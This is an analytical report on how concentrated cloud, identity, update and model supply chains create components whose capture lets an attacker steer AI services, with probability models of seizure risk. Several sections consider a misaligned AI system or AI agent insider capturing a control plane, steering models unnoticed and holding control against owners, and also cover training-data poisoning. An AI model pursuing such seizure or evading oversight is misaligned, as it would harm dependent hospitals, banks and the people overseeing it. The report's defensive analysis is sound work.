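# Single points of seizure in concentrated AI infrastructure

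## What a single point of seizure is

A single point of seizure is a component of a computer system whose capture lets the captor direct whatever depends on it. Most people who use an artificial intelligence (AI) model reach it through a cloud company that owns the computers it runs on, a login service that checks who they are, and a developer that decides which version of the model they get. Only a few firms fill each role. A person or an AI system that took control of one such component might also gain control of much else.

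The name adapts an older engineering term, "single point of failure." SNIA's *Single Point Of Failure*, a dictionary entry from a data-storage trade association, defines this as any one component or path whose failure would make the whole system inoperable.

A component can be a single point of failure without being a single point of seizure, and vice versa. The only power cable into a data centre is a single point of failure, but someone who gets hold of it can only cut it. A software update server is closer to the reverse, because hardly anyone will notice if it is down for a week, but whoever controls it can put code on every machine that installs its updates. A list of components whose loss would halt a system is therefore a poor guide to which components are worth capturing. Installing a spare, the usual remedy for failure, doesn't protect against seizure. A second update server that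 copies whatever the first one sends will also copy a captor's code, and if either server can issue updates by itself, there are now two places to attack.

### The parts involved

Cloud engineers divide a system into a control plane and a data plane. The data plane consists of the machines that do the work, such as answering requests or running a model. The control plane configures, starts, stops and updates those machines. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), builds most of its services this way. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to routers, the devices that direct internet traffic. A router's data plane moves packets of data according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. When a customer asks AWS for a new virtual machine, the control plane finds a physical computer with room, connects it to the network, prepares a disk, generates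 credentials and adds the security rules. The control plane therefore controls both what runs and who may access it.

AWS's *Control planes and data planes* describes the control plane as the machinery that makes changes and delivers them to wherever they take effect. AWS keeps data planes deliberately simple, because parts with fewer complications break less often. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* explains, from a customer's side, that the control plane for virtual machines can fail completely without disturbing the machines already running. This arrangement is good for reliability but does much less against seizure, because the control plane works equally well for a captor. Separating the two planes does not by itself give a machine any way to distinguish the owner's instructions from a captor's.

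The identity system does that job. An identity provider is a service that confirms who a person or program is and issues proof that other services accept. A "sign in with" button on a shopping site, for example, leads to one. The proof is usually a token, a digital pass that gives its holder specific permissions, usually for a limited time. Many services accept a token from whoever presents it, as a cinema accepts a ticket.

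A signing key is a secret number used to mark tokens or software as genuine. Other machines can check the mark without knowing the secret. A thief who steals one token has one user's permissions until it expires, but a thief who steals the signing key may be able to make valid tokens for anyone the key covers.

An update channel is how a supplier sends new software, settings or model versions to machines in use. Updates need to arrive quickly, since a late security fix does little good, so the machines often install them without a person checking them first.

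Blast radius is the share of users or machines that one fault or compromise can affect. AWS's *fault tolerance and fault isolation* describes the modules of a system as "fault containers" that keep a breakdown from spreading. Blast radius depends on the kind of event, so a figure calculated for accidents can be badly misleading about attacks. For example, if a provider has ten separate sites and one administrator login that works at all of them, a fire at one site could affect a tenth of the company, while a thief with the login could affect all of it.

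### One service, broken and then captured

A hypothetical company illustrates how failure and seizure differ. It runs an AI model in the cloud for four hundred customers, including a hospital group that uses it to sort referral letters by urgency and a bank that uses it to screen payments for fraud.

One morning a faulty change takes down the company's control plane. The machines already running keep serving requests, but the company cannot add machines or replace the ones that fail, so some customers begin to see errors as demand rises. If the data plane failed too, all customers would see errors. Letters pile up at the hospital, and the bank goes back to its old screening rules. But everybody knows that something is wrong, and nobody is working against the engineers who repair the fault.

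Some months later, someone obtains a token with an administrator's permissions, and the control plane keeps working as designed. The captor could switch the service off, which would look to customers like the earlier outage. The captor could also leave it on and replace the model with an altered one, so that the bank's screening passes payments to certain accounts and the hospital's urgent letters go into the routine pile. Customers would still get prompt, well-formed answers, and the company's monitoring, if built to detect outages, would show a healthy service.

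Suppose an employee then notices and the company tries to take back its service. If the captor has removed the owners' administrator accounts and replaced their keys, the control plane may reject the company's instructions.

### Stop, steer and keep

The example contains three powers that are easy to confuse because each can be called "control". The power to stop a service means being able to deny it to those who depend on it. The power to steer it means being able to make it do the captor's work while it runs. The power to keep it means being able to hold on to it after its owners have discovered the seizure and are trying to recover it.

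Seizure differs from sabotage in that the captor can steer the system. A captor who can steer it may lack the power to keep it, but may not need that power while nobody notices. Keeping a system is harder than the example suggests, because the owners of a data centre can generally walk in and turn off the power. A captor can more plausibly leave them with a choice between a service the captor controls and no service at all. That choice is harder the more customers rely on the service. A hospital that can only sort its letters with the model can't shut it off at once, as a company with paper procedures and trained staff could. Much also depends on whether the owners need the captured component to regain control, for instance because their engineers log in to the recovery tools through the compromised identity provider.

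A captor who holds these powers but doesn't use them has still changed the position of everyone who depends on the service. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) similarly defines "domination" as having illegitimate power over other people, even if no one exercises it. He distinguishes domination from "incapacitation", in which people lose the capacity to build decent lives for themselves, for example because they can no longer get food or shelter, and from "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

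The power to stop an essential service could incapacitate the people who need it, and the power to steer one could amount to domination. Disenfranchisement would require far more power, enough to keep control of a very large part of what society runs on against everyone who wanted it back. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. Capturing a single cloud provider, however large, would fall well short of it.

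### Four kinds of actor

An outside attacker, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, first has to gain access. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, already has some of the permissions needed for a seizure, but has to get past whatever checks the organisation places on its own staff.

A supplier or a government may be able to seize control without defeating any security measure. The company that runs an update channel is entitled to send updates through it, and a state may have the legal authority to order the company to send a particular one. This is still seizure, because the right extends only to the component, and the customers never agreed to lose command of their own machines.

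The remaining actor is a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Bales sets out the standard argument for worrying about such systems, which is that money, computing power and similar resources help with almost any goal, so a system that is good at pursuing goals may come to seek them. Experts disagree sharply about the danger. Bales reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, take it seriously. Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

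An AI system could start as an outsider or an insider. The insider's position deserves more attention than it usually gets in accounts of machines that hack their way to power, because companies now give AI agents permissions inside their own systems so that the agents can do useful work. Bales writes that AI systems spread through the economy might be able to seize further power, at least if they could coordinate, and he treats their ability to cooperate as an open question. A single point of seizure might make that question less important, because a system that captured the control plane behind a million copies of a model could reconfigure the copies without needing them to cooperate.

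### Where the argument comes from

The worry about central control of many machines is older than today's AI services. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years. They warned that if one AI system on a central server controlled many robots, a single attack could make the robots fail together on an otherwise implausible scale. In their worst case, an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons leads to large-scale friendly fire or the targeting of civilians. They called these "failures", but the weapons would still be running, and in this report's terms an attacker who chose those targets would be steering them.

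The same passage covers a second arrangement, in which the robots have no common server but run identical AI systems that receive the same input. This arrangement has no central point to seize. The danger is correlated failure, in which several systems fail together because they share a component or a weakness. Breaking up a central server would not reduce that danger.

In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a manufacturer guarantees that a security robot is hack-proof. Criminals bypass the robot's defences by infecting its administrator's computer and taking her password. They put the password up for sale, and the buyer will have full access to the robot.

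Brundage and colleagues also gave the main reason to doubt that concentration is simply bad for security. DJI held about 70% of the world market for consumer drones at the time, and they judged that this made drone hardware easier to understand and govern than AI software. A government that wants drones to resist tampering can set a standard for a few manufacturers far more easily than for thousands. The same is true of clouds and identity providers, so we can't tell from the number of suppliers whether a concentrated industry is more or less exposed to seizure.

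Brundage and colleagues considered only people who misuse or compromise AI systems, leaving aside unintended harm and the slower effects of AI on society. In *Position*, a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) address those slower effects and develop the idea of gradual disempowerment. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as AI replaces the human labour and thought on which these now depend. They contrast this with an abrupt takeover, and in their account no AI system has to seize anything.

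Critics have replied that the persuasive versions of the gradual disempowerment story either still need misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people, which is bad but different. They have also said that a slow process leaves time to respond. Replying to one such critic online, one of the paper's authors wrote that he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thought it increases the risk of takeover, much as competitive races between developers do, but more generally. He added that the paper had not worked out the relationship, and that his co-authors might not share all his views. His comment is only slight evidence for this hypothesis, but centralised infrastructure offers one concrete way in which it could be true.

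Suppose that hospitals, banks and ministries gradually hand work to AI services, each for sensible reasons, and that most of those services depend on the same few control planes, identity providers and update channels. Nobody has seized anything yet, but a thief who steals one signing key now gains more than they would have before the handover, and the owners have more to lose by switching the service off. The gradual handover would then have made a sudden seizure easier, and the time it left for a response would help only if people acted before anything had visibly gone wrong.

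The hypothesis to test is that gradual reliance on centralised AI services lowers the capability that an actor, human or artificial, would need for a sudden seizure. This link would be weak if large providers defend themselves so much better than small ones that the added difficulty of seizing them offsets the larger gain. It would also be weak if captured components mostly give the captor the power to stop services, or if owners can regain control before the captor has done much with it.

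## How few suppliers stand behind AI services

An AI service has several layers, including chips, cloud, model and login. Someone seizing control of a layer gains most where many customers share one supplier. Market shares help show where this happens, but they measure dependence only indirectly, and what they measure varies by layer.

### Market shares and what they count

The best figures are for cloud infrastructure. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports estimates from the market research firm Synergy for the third quarter of 2026. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure that quarter. AWS took 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Alibaba and Oracle had 4% each, and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, had 3%. Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce had 2% each, and twelve more companies had about 1% each.

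These shares cover rented machines, ready-made platforms for running software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that AI-specific services make up about a third of the total, so a company's share of the AI part could be quite different. Shares also depend on which services are counted. For the second quarter, ServerNews' *Рынок облачных услуг во II квартале показал самый высокий темп роста* (2026) gives the three largest firms 63% of the whole market but 67% of the public cloud alone.

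Economists often summarise such a list with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. For the cloud market in the third quarter the sum is

26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + (3 × 2²) + (12 × 1²) = 1,358.

The firms too small to list could add about ten points at most. A market of slightly more than seven equal firms would also score near 1,360, which is below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. The score has also fallen slightly. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the big three at 29%, 20% and 13% a year earlier. The squares of their shares added up to 1,410 then and add up to 1,293 now, mostly because Amazon's share fell.

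Paid access to AI models is harder to measure, because many customers buy from more than one developer. Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and expenses, tracks which AI developers its business customers pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that 43.8% of them paid Anthropic in September 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 55.9% paid for AI of any kind. For October, Inc. Russia (2026) gives 44.8% for Anthropic, 40.6% for OpenAI and 56.8% for AI of any kind.

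These percentages overlap, so they are not market shares and can't be used in the index. The two September figures add up to 84.4%, which is 28.5 points more than the share of customers paying for any AI. At least 28.5% of Ramp's customers, or about half of those that pay for AI, must therefore have paid both developers.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, likewise reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI by September. Inc. Russia warns against applying Ramp's numbers to all US firms, because its roughly 85,000 customers are unusually comfortable with digital finance and the data omit free tools and employees' personal subscriptions. Counting customers also gives a firm with one subscription the same weight as a firm that has reorganized around AI. In October the median customer spent $16.32 per employee,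 while the median among the top 1% was about $10,200. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the companies in Ramp's data.

Surveys of large companies differ on which AI model supplier leads. a16z's *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56% of the surveyed companies' spending on models. An older Menlo Ventures survey, reported in National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), put Anthropic first with 32% of use in working products, ahead of Google at 20% and Meta at 9%. The two surveys were done at different times, and one measures spending while the other measures use. Both a16z and Menlo Ventures are venture capital firms, and each put a company it has invested in at the top.

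*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers and AI researchers, cites another source's figure that three developers account for over 80% of deployments. If those shares don't overlap, the index for models must be at least 2,130, the value for three equal shares of 26.7%. The model layer would then be considerably more concentrated than the cloud layer, whichever developer has the largest share.

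Revenue is a weaker guide to a supplier's control in the two remaining layers. Nvidia sells most AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models, so it has great influence over who can build new services. But a chip maker normally has little live control over chips it has delivered, apart from supplying their software updates. Workforce identity services, from large suppliers such as Microsoft and Okta, sign employees in to their employer's systems. An employer may pay far less for this service than for its cloud, yet the service can give access to almost everything its staff use, including the cloud.

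### Why shares understate dependence

Market share can understate how many applications depend on a supplier, because one application may use many services that run on different suppliers. Suppose an application uses three outside services, and each has a 26% chance of running on AWS, matching AWS's share of spending. If the choices were independent, the chance that at least one service runs on AWS would be 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%. With ten services it would be 95%. These figures are only illustrative, because real choices aren't independent and spending is a rough guide to how many services run on each supplier. Still, most applications could plausibly depend, at least indirectly, on a supplier with about a quarter of the market.

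Suppliers also rent from one another. The list Haranas reports includes Anthropic, Snowflake and Databricks as cloud providers in their own right, although all of them run at least partly on the big three's machines. The index counts them as competitors of AWS, which they are, but someone who captured the part of AWS they run on might reach them as well.

Suppose the hospital group that uses AI to sort referral letters buys the application from a small software company. When a doctor opens the application in a browser, the request goes first to a content network, a set of servers around the world that deliver web pages quickly and filter out hostile traffic. The browser then gets a token from an identity provider. The application runs on a rented cloud machine and sends the letter to a model provider, along with a secret key that shows which account to charge. The model provider runs the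 model on machines rented from a cloud company, and the answer comes back the same way.

The software company worries about relying on one model provider and signs up a second. But both providers may rent from the same cloud company, perhaps in the same region, and the software company's engineers probably manage both accounts through one identity provider. The application's server also holds the secret keys for both, so whoever controls that server can read every letter and change every answer, regardless of which model produced it. The second provider protects the hospital if the first has a fault of its own, but not if the problem is in a layer that both depend on.

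The hospital would have difficulty finding this out. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain that runs from the developer that trains a model, through the companies that adapt it, to the organisation that uses it. Nobody in the chain sees all of it. The user may be unaware of a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier hasn't noticed it either, or because it arises only when the suppliers' parts interact. Two providers that share a cloud region can create this last kind of risk, though neither has done anything wrong and they may not know about each other. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that when many firms across an industry build on the same few models, they acquire a shared dependency that no single firm can see or fix on its own.

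### Is a second model supplier independent?

Even if the hospital's two providers share no cloud, login service or content network, their models could make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) works out how shared mistakes affect the value of a second opinion when one model writes a program and another looks for flaws in it.

It is tempting to multiply the two error rates. If the first model leaves a flaw in 10% of programs, and the second misses 10% of flaws, then flaws should get past both in 1% of programs. This holds only if the models' failures are unrelated. The general formula is

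P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

Here b is the chance that the builder leaves a flaw on a particular task, and t is the chance that the tester misses it. E is the average over all tasks. The last term, the covariance, is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same tasks.

Suppose that a fifth of tasks are hard, that each model fails on half of the hard tasks, and that neither fails on an easy one. Each model still fails on 10% of all tasks. But both fail together on a quarter of the hard tasks, or 5% of all tasks, which is five times the 1% obtained by multiplying their failure rates. Ghanem calls this multiple the coincident-failure ratio. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The ratio can be below 1 when each model is strong where the other is weak.

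Programs written by different people don't fail independently either. In a 1980s experiment, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that different people had written from one specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem reports that two 2026 preprints repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial common-mode failure, meaning that separately written programs failed together. The relevance of this finding to adding a second supplier depends on how many of the programs came from different developers' models, because agents that run on one model would be expected to share its mistakes.

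Ghanem also reviews results that compare different models. An analysis of about 331,000 programs by nine leading models found at least 62% vulnerable, with only marginal differences between the models and broadly the same kinds of error. Similar kinds of error don't prove that the models fail on the same tasks, which is what the covariance measures. Goel and colleagues came closer to measuring it. They looked at whether models make the same mistakes, and adjusted for the agreement expected by chance, since two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are usually right. They found that the errors of more capable models are more correlated. If that trend holds, a second model used as a reviewer will become less independent as it becomes more accurate.

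A likely cause is that developers train on much of the same material. Ghanem lists six things two models can share, including training data, ancestry and the tools around them, and notes that changing vendor addresses only one of them and part of another. The new vendor's model has usually trained on the same public code and web text. A program that checks fixed rules, or a mathematical proof, is more independent of the model that wrote the code, but only for the faults it covers. The broader claim in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, that models which write, defend and attack software will all fail together, is still a hypothesis, as Ghanem says.

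All of this concerns mistakes, whereas a seizure is deliberate. A thief who steals an administrator's token at one developer gains nothing at the other, however similar their models are, unless the two share an underlying layer. An attacker who plants misleading text in public training data might reach both models, and research that Ghanem cites found such poisoning practical at modest cost. A deceptive input can also work on both, because inputs that fool one model often fool similar models. A second supplier's independence therefore depends on the type of attack, and a customer can't judge it only by checking that the vendor is different.

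### The argument about monoculture

People who worry about reliance on a few AI suppliers often compare it with farming, where a field planted with a single crop can fail all at once. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for the correlated failure of AI agents that are built on similar models and are vulnerable to the same inputs.

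Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about algorithmic monoculture has gone too far. In decisions such as hiring, critics fear that if every employer uses the same algorithm, the people it ranks lowest will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms, and each firm hires its highest-ranked candidate among those still available. A shared algorithm could rank the candidates in six ways, and any given candidate comes last and gets no job in two of them. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings, and the same candidate gets no job in 12, so the risk is one in three either way.

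Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the reply depends on knowing nothing about the algorithms in advance. If every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, a shared one is certain to shut a group out, while a mixture might not. If none has such a bias, the shared algorithm is safer. Provided the shared algorithm is no better than the others, they accept a different objection, that a variety of algorithms brings in more information. Combining all the algorithms into one could remove this advantage, though they are unsure whether that is practical.

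Their subject is the quality of decisions, and the main reply doesn't apply to capture. When a hiring algorithm wrongly rejects a candidate, someone else gets the job, so a shared mistake mostly changes who loses. But when a captor steers a fraud-screening model that forty banks use, a fraudulent payment that gets through at one bank doesn't stop another from getting through at the next, so the losses add up.

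Two of their smaller points do apply to capture, one in favor of concentration and one against it. They observe that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to detect, because the outcomes trace back to one ranking. A single model is likewise easier to inspect for tampering than forty, though this helps only if somebody inspects it. Combining many algorithms into one would improve decisions, because the result could draw on the variety of its parts, but it would also make capture easier, because a captor would need to alter only the step that combines their answers.

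### Using several suppliers

A second supplier is most useful once a seizure has been discovered, because a hospital with a tested alternative can then leave the captured service. Ramp reports that companies are finding it easier to switch between models and that customers have more bargaining power over contracts than suppliers do. But a firm that pays two developers doesn't necessarily have a fallback. Many such firms may use one developer for writing software and the other for answering customers, and may never have tried to swap them.

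A second supplier can raise or lower the risk from a seizure that nobody has noticed yet, depending on how the customer combines the two. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of capture in a given year, independent of the other. If the hospital sends half its letters to each and acts on every answer, the chance that a captor is steering some of its letters rises to nearly 4%, though each capture affects only half of them. If the hospital acts only when both models agree and passes the other letters to a person, a captor would need to control both models to get a wrong answer through, and the chance falls to 0.04%. The second arrangement roughly doubles the cost of running the models, and it brings back the problem of correlated errors, since two models that make the same mistake will agree.

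Every additional supplier also means more accounts, keys and staff permissions to protect. Some companies handle this with a gateway, a program that holds the keys to several models and sends each request to whichever is cheapest or still working. A gateway makes switching easy but creates a new single point of seizure.

The case for variety is stronger for the economy as a whole than for any one customer. A hospital group gains little if other hospitals use a different model, but an insurer that covers all of them gains a lot. Insurers can manage accidents that strike their customers at different times. Trout and colleagues use the term "accumulation risk" for the possibility that one event produces claims from a large share of customers at once. They advise insurers to exclude some of these losses for now, including losses from a model provider's failure. Customers would then bear those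 losses themselves, and most couldn't reduce them much through their own choice of supplier.

### What financial regulators have done

Financial regulators have gone further than most in treating dependence on a few suppliers as a shared problem. In a survey that UK authorities published in November 2024, about three quarters of financial firms were already using AI, and about a sixth of the uses involved the kind of model behind chatbots. Shelby describes how the authorities then turned their attention to the suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that the concentration of models and infrastructure among outside providers could put the whole financial system at risk.

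The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage and test their technology, including what they buy from others, and it gives European authorities direct oversight of the technology providers they designate as critical. The authorities' first list, published in November 2025, had 19 providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

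The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties". A 2023 law allows the Treasury to designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, and regulators published the accompanying rules in November 2024. In July 2026, Shelby described the designation of major AI and cloud providers as still only expected by commentators.

Both regimes exist mainly to keep services running. UK rules, for example, make a firm set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, meaning the most disruption it could accept, which firms usually state as a length of time. Shelby criticises this because an AI model can get worse without stopping, and that would not breach a rule about outages. Shelby is concerned with ordinary deterioration, but such a rule would also miss a captor who steers a model without interrupting it. Shelby proposes monitoring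 the model's inputs and the accuracy of its outputs, and deciding in advance how inaccurate it may become before the firm treats it as having failed. That would catch a clumsy captor, but one who altered the handling of a few chosen accounts might hardly change the average accuracy.

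## How centralisation changes the capability an attacker needs

The capability threshold for a seizure is the least skill, effort and access with which an attacker would probably succeed. Centralisation could lower this threshold by reducing the number of suppliers an attacker must breach to control most of what a society runs on. It could also raise the threshold, because each supplier may be much harder to breach. A short calculation shows how much harder each would have to be to offset the smaller number.

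### One supplier or ten

Suppose that ten suppliers each serve a tenth of all customers. Over a year, an attacker has a 0.2 probability of breaching any given supplier, and success at one doesn't change the odds at the others. Suppose also that whoever controls six of the ten controls society. These numbers don't come from data and only illustrate the comparison. The last assumption is the crudest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that it is much easier to show that AI could cause severe disruption than to show that people would permanently lose control, because they might still intervene and recover.

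The probability of breaching exactly k suppliers is the number of ways to choose k from ten, multiplied by 0.2 to the power k and by 0.8 to the power 10 − k. Adding the results for six, seven, eight, nine and ten gives

(210 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁴) + (120 × 0.2⁷ × 0.8³) + (45 × 0.2⁸ × 0.8²) + (10 × 0.2⁹ × 0.8) + 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0064,

or about 1 in 157. If one central supplier served everyone, the attacker would have to breach only that one. It would be as safe against a majority seizure as the ten are together only if the attacker's chance of breaching it were no more than 1 in 157, which is 31 times lower than the chance at a small supplier.

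Suppose the central supplier falls short of that but is still ten times as hard to breach as a small one, so the attacker has a 2% chance of breaching it in a year. On average, the attacker captures 2% of customers in a year, against 20% with ten small suppliers. But the chance of capturing a majority is also 2%, about three times as high as with the small suppliers. With ten small suppliers, the attacker has an 89% chance of capturing at least one but will rarely capture most of them.

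Which arrangement is better depends on how much extra harm a majority seizure does, beyond the harm of the individual breaches. Suppose capturing one small supplier does 1 unit of harm and a majority seizure adds H units. The average harm is then 2 + 0.0064H with ten suppliers and 0.2 + 0.02H with one. These are equal when H is about 132, so ten suppliers are better only if losing control of society adds more than 13 times the ordinary harm of capturing all ten.

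Records of past breaches give a little evidence on whether harm grows faster than the number of victims. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) cites data in which the median breach of a single organisation cost $77,200 and the median breach that spread to others cost $999,500. The second figure is 13 times the first, although there were only about eight downstream victims for each organisation where a breach began. This suggests some extra harm, but far less than the calculation requires. However, commercial breaches can't show how much harm a takeover would do, and anyone who thinks a takeover could be permanent will expect a multiple far higher than 13.

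Comparing one supplier with ten also leaves out the current arrangement in cloud computing, where three large providers hold most of the market. Suppose three equal suppliers serve everyone, and each is as hard to breach as the central one. An attacker needs two of them for a majority, and the chance of breaching at least two is (3 × 0.02² × 0.98) + 0.02³, or about 0.0012. The average loss stays at 2%. On these numbers, a few strong suppliers are better than either one or ten, provided that each can afford the central supplier's defences and the same attack doesn't work on all of them.

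### When all ten share a weakness

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case that having many machines doesn't by itself protect anyone. The report, by seven security experts, argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. Schneier, one of the seven, revisited the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). Widespread use of one operating system is compared to single-crop farming, because one flaw exposes everyone who runs it.

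To add this to the calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten suppliers share one weakness, in which case they fall together with probability 0.2. The chance of a majority seizure becomes

(0.9 × 0.0064) + (0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.026.

This is four times the earlier figure and slightly more than the central supplier's 0.02. Nearly four fifths of it comes from the shared weakness, so strengthening each small supplier's separate defences would help little unless it also reduced that risk. With the same 10% chance of a shared weakness, the figure for three strong suppliers rises to only 0.003, because the attacker would still have to get past a strong defence.

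A 10% chance seems modest for AI services, because many of them rent from the same cloud providers and run similar models. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI changes the security of critical infrastructure, describes how such shared dependencies can expose otherwise separate organisations, but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

Schneier came to think that the 2003 argument had serious flaws. One was that computers differ more than potatoes do, even when they run the same software. The Storm worm was particularly virulent, yet it infected between one and ten million of the more than a billion machines it might have reached. The rest had different firewalls, settings, updates or antivirus programs. On that evidence, it is too pessimistic to assume that all ten suppliers would be compromised together.

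But the variety that stopped Storm came from a billion machines run by many different owners. A cloud company that configures a million machines from one control plane removes much of that variety, usually for good reasons. Storm is therefore weaker evidence about today's large providers than about the home and office computers of its time.

Schneier also argued that running two operating systems takes more expertise than running one, so a company may end up with two badly configured systems instead of one good one. He thought two varieties were little better than one, since the South American potatoes that resisted disease came in hundreds of varieties. The calculation partly contradicts this second point, because going from one strong supplier to three cut the chance of a majority seizure from 0.02 to 0.0012, as an attacker needed to breach two. But Schneier had in mind a network where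 a flaw in any component lets an attacker in, and in such a network a second component does add a second way in.

### When defenders notice

The calculation so far assumes that nobody notices the attacker. Suppose instead that defenders notice each successful intrusion with probability 0.3, and that noticing one ends the whole campaign. The six intrusions needed for a majority of ten suppliers then all go unseen with probability 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, while a single intrusion at the central supplier goes unseen with probability 0.7. Leaving shared weaknesses aside, the chance of an unseen majority seizure is 0.0064 × 0.12, or about 0.00075, with ten suppliers and 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014 with one. A majority seizure is therefore about 19 times as likely with one supplier as with ten, compared with three times as likely when detection is ignored.

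Ten competitors might not warn each other about intrusions. If detection at one supplier shut the attacker out of only that supplier, the figure for ten suppliers would be 0.00095, which is still tiny because the attacker needs so many of them.

Detection helps much less if one action can exploit a shared weakness at all ten suppliers, as when they automatically install updates from one server and an attacker captures it. Defenders then have one chance to notice, and the figure for ten suppliers rises to about 0.015, roughly the same as for the central supplier. If the suppliers only run the same flawed program, the attacker has to exploit the flaw separately at each one, so defenders have six chances and the figure is only 0.003.

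### Hubs and weakest links

Real suppliers are not equal, and an attacker can choose among them. Albert, Jeong and Barabási studied how these two conditions affect a network in their 2000 paper *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They built two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, nearly all nodes had about the same number of links. In the other, a scale-free network, most nodes had few links and a small number of hubs had very many. They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average number of steps between the remaining nodes.

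Removing 5% of nodes at random did not change this distance in the scale-free network, because random removal mostly hits nodes with few links. Removing the most connected 5% doubled it. In the more even network, the choice of nodes hardly mattered. When nodes were removed starting with the most connected, the scale-free network broke into isolated pieces after losing about 18% of its nodes, and the more even network did so after losing about 28%.

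The same pattern held in a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of them at random had no effect on the average distance between nodes, but removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing about 3% in this targeted way, fewer than 200 nodes, broke the network into disconnected pieces. A good record of surviving accidents is therefore little evidence to a customer that a network would survive an attacker who picks targets.

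*Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, a 2005 reply, disputed the internet result on the grounds that a node can have many links without holding the network together. A router may have thousands of links because it connects thousands of homes at the edge of the network, and losing it would cut off only those homes. Both papers are also hard to apply to seizure, because Albert and colleagues removed nodes, whereas an attacker who seizes them keeps them running, and control depends more on permissions than on connections. For example, a server that holds a signing key might have only two links and still be the most valuable machine in the company.

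Which component matters depends on how the defences combine. Varian's 2004 chapter *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses a city wall to distinguish three cases. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the builders' combined effort. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

Varian then asked how safety changes as the number of builders grows, assuming that they all value the city's safety equally but that effort costs some of them more than others. A larger group is likely to have both a lower lowest cost and a higher highest cost. In the total-effort case, safety improves because the lowest-cost builder does all the work while the others free ride. In the weakest-link case, safety gets worse because nobody gains from building higher than the highest-cost builder is willing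 to go. If all the builders are identical, adding more of them changes nothing in either case.

The ten suppliers fit none of these cases exactly. An attacker who needs six of them has to get past the sixth weakest, whose defences are likely to be near the middle of the range, so one careless supplier isn't enough for the attack to succeed. But the suppliers become a weakest-link system if any one of them can issue instructions that the others' machines accept. They also have a total-effort problem if they all use the same free software library, since each can leave checking it to the others, and a shared weakness could then arise without anyone noticing.

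### Do large suppliers defend themselves better?

There are good reasons to expect large suppliers to be harder to breach. Schneier argued that one system locked down by experts is far more secure than two run by people with less expertise. Geer, Jardine and Leverett agree that size can help, citing a finding that small financial firms suffer larger direct losses from cyber incidents than big ones, possibly because small firms spend less on security. An antivirus company with more users sees new malicious software sooner, and Gmail can use reports from its many users to filter spam for all of them.

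One objection to centralisation is that size attracts attackers. In one model, attackers have no reason to write malware for Macs until Macs reach at least a sixth of the market, even if they are no better protected than Windows machines. Over many attacks, a small chance of failure adds up. A defence that stops 90% of attacks has less than a 1% chance of stopping all of the first 44. For a defence that stops 99%, the chance of stopping every attack falls below 1% after 459 attacks, and for one that stops 99.9%, after about 4,600.

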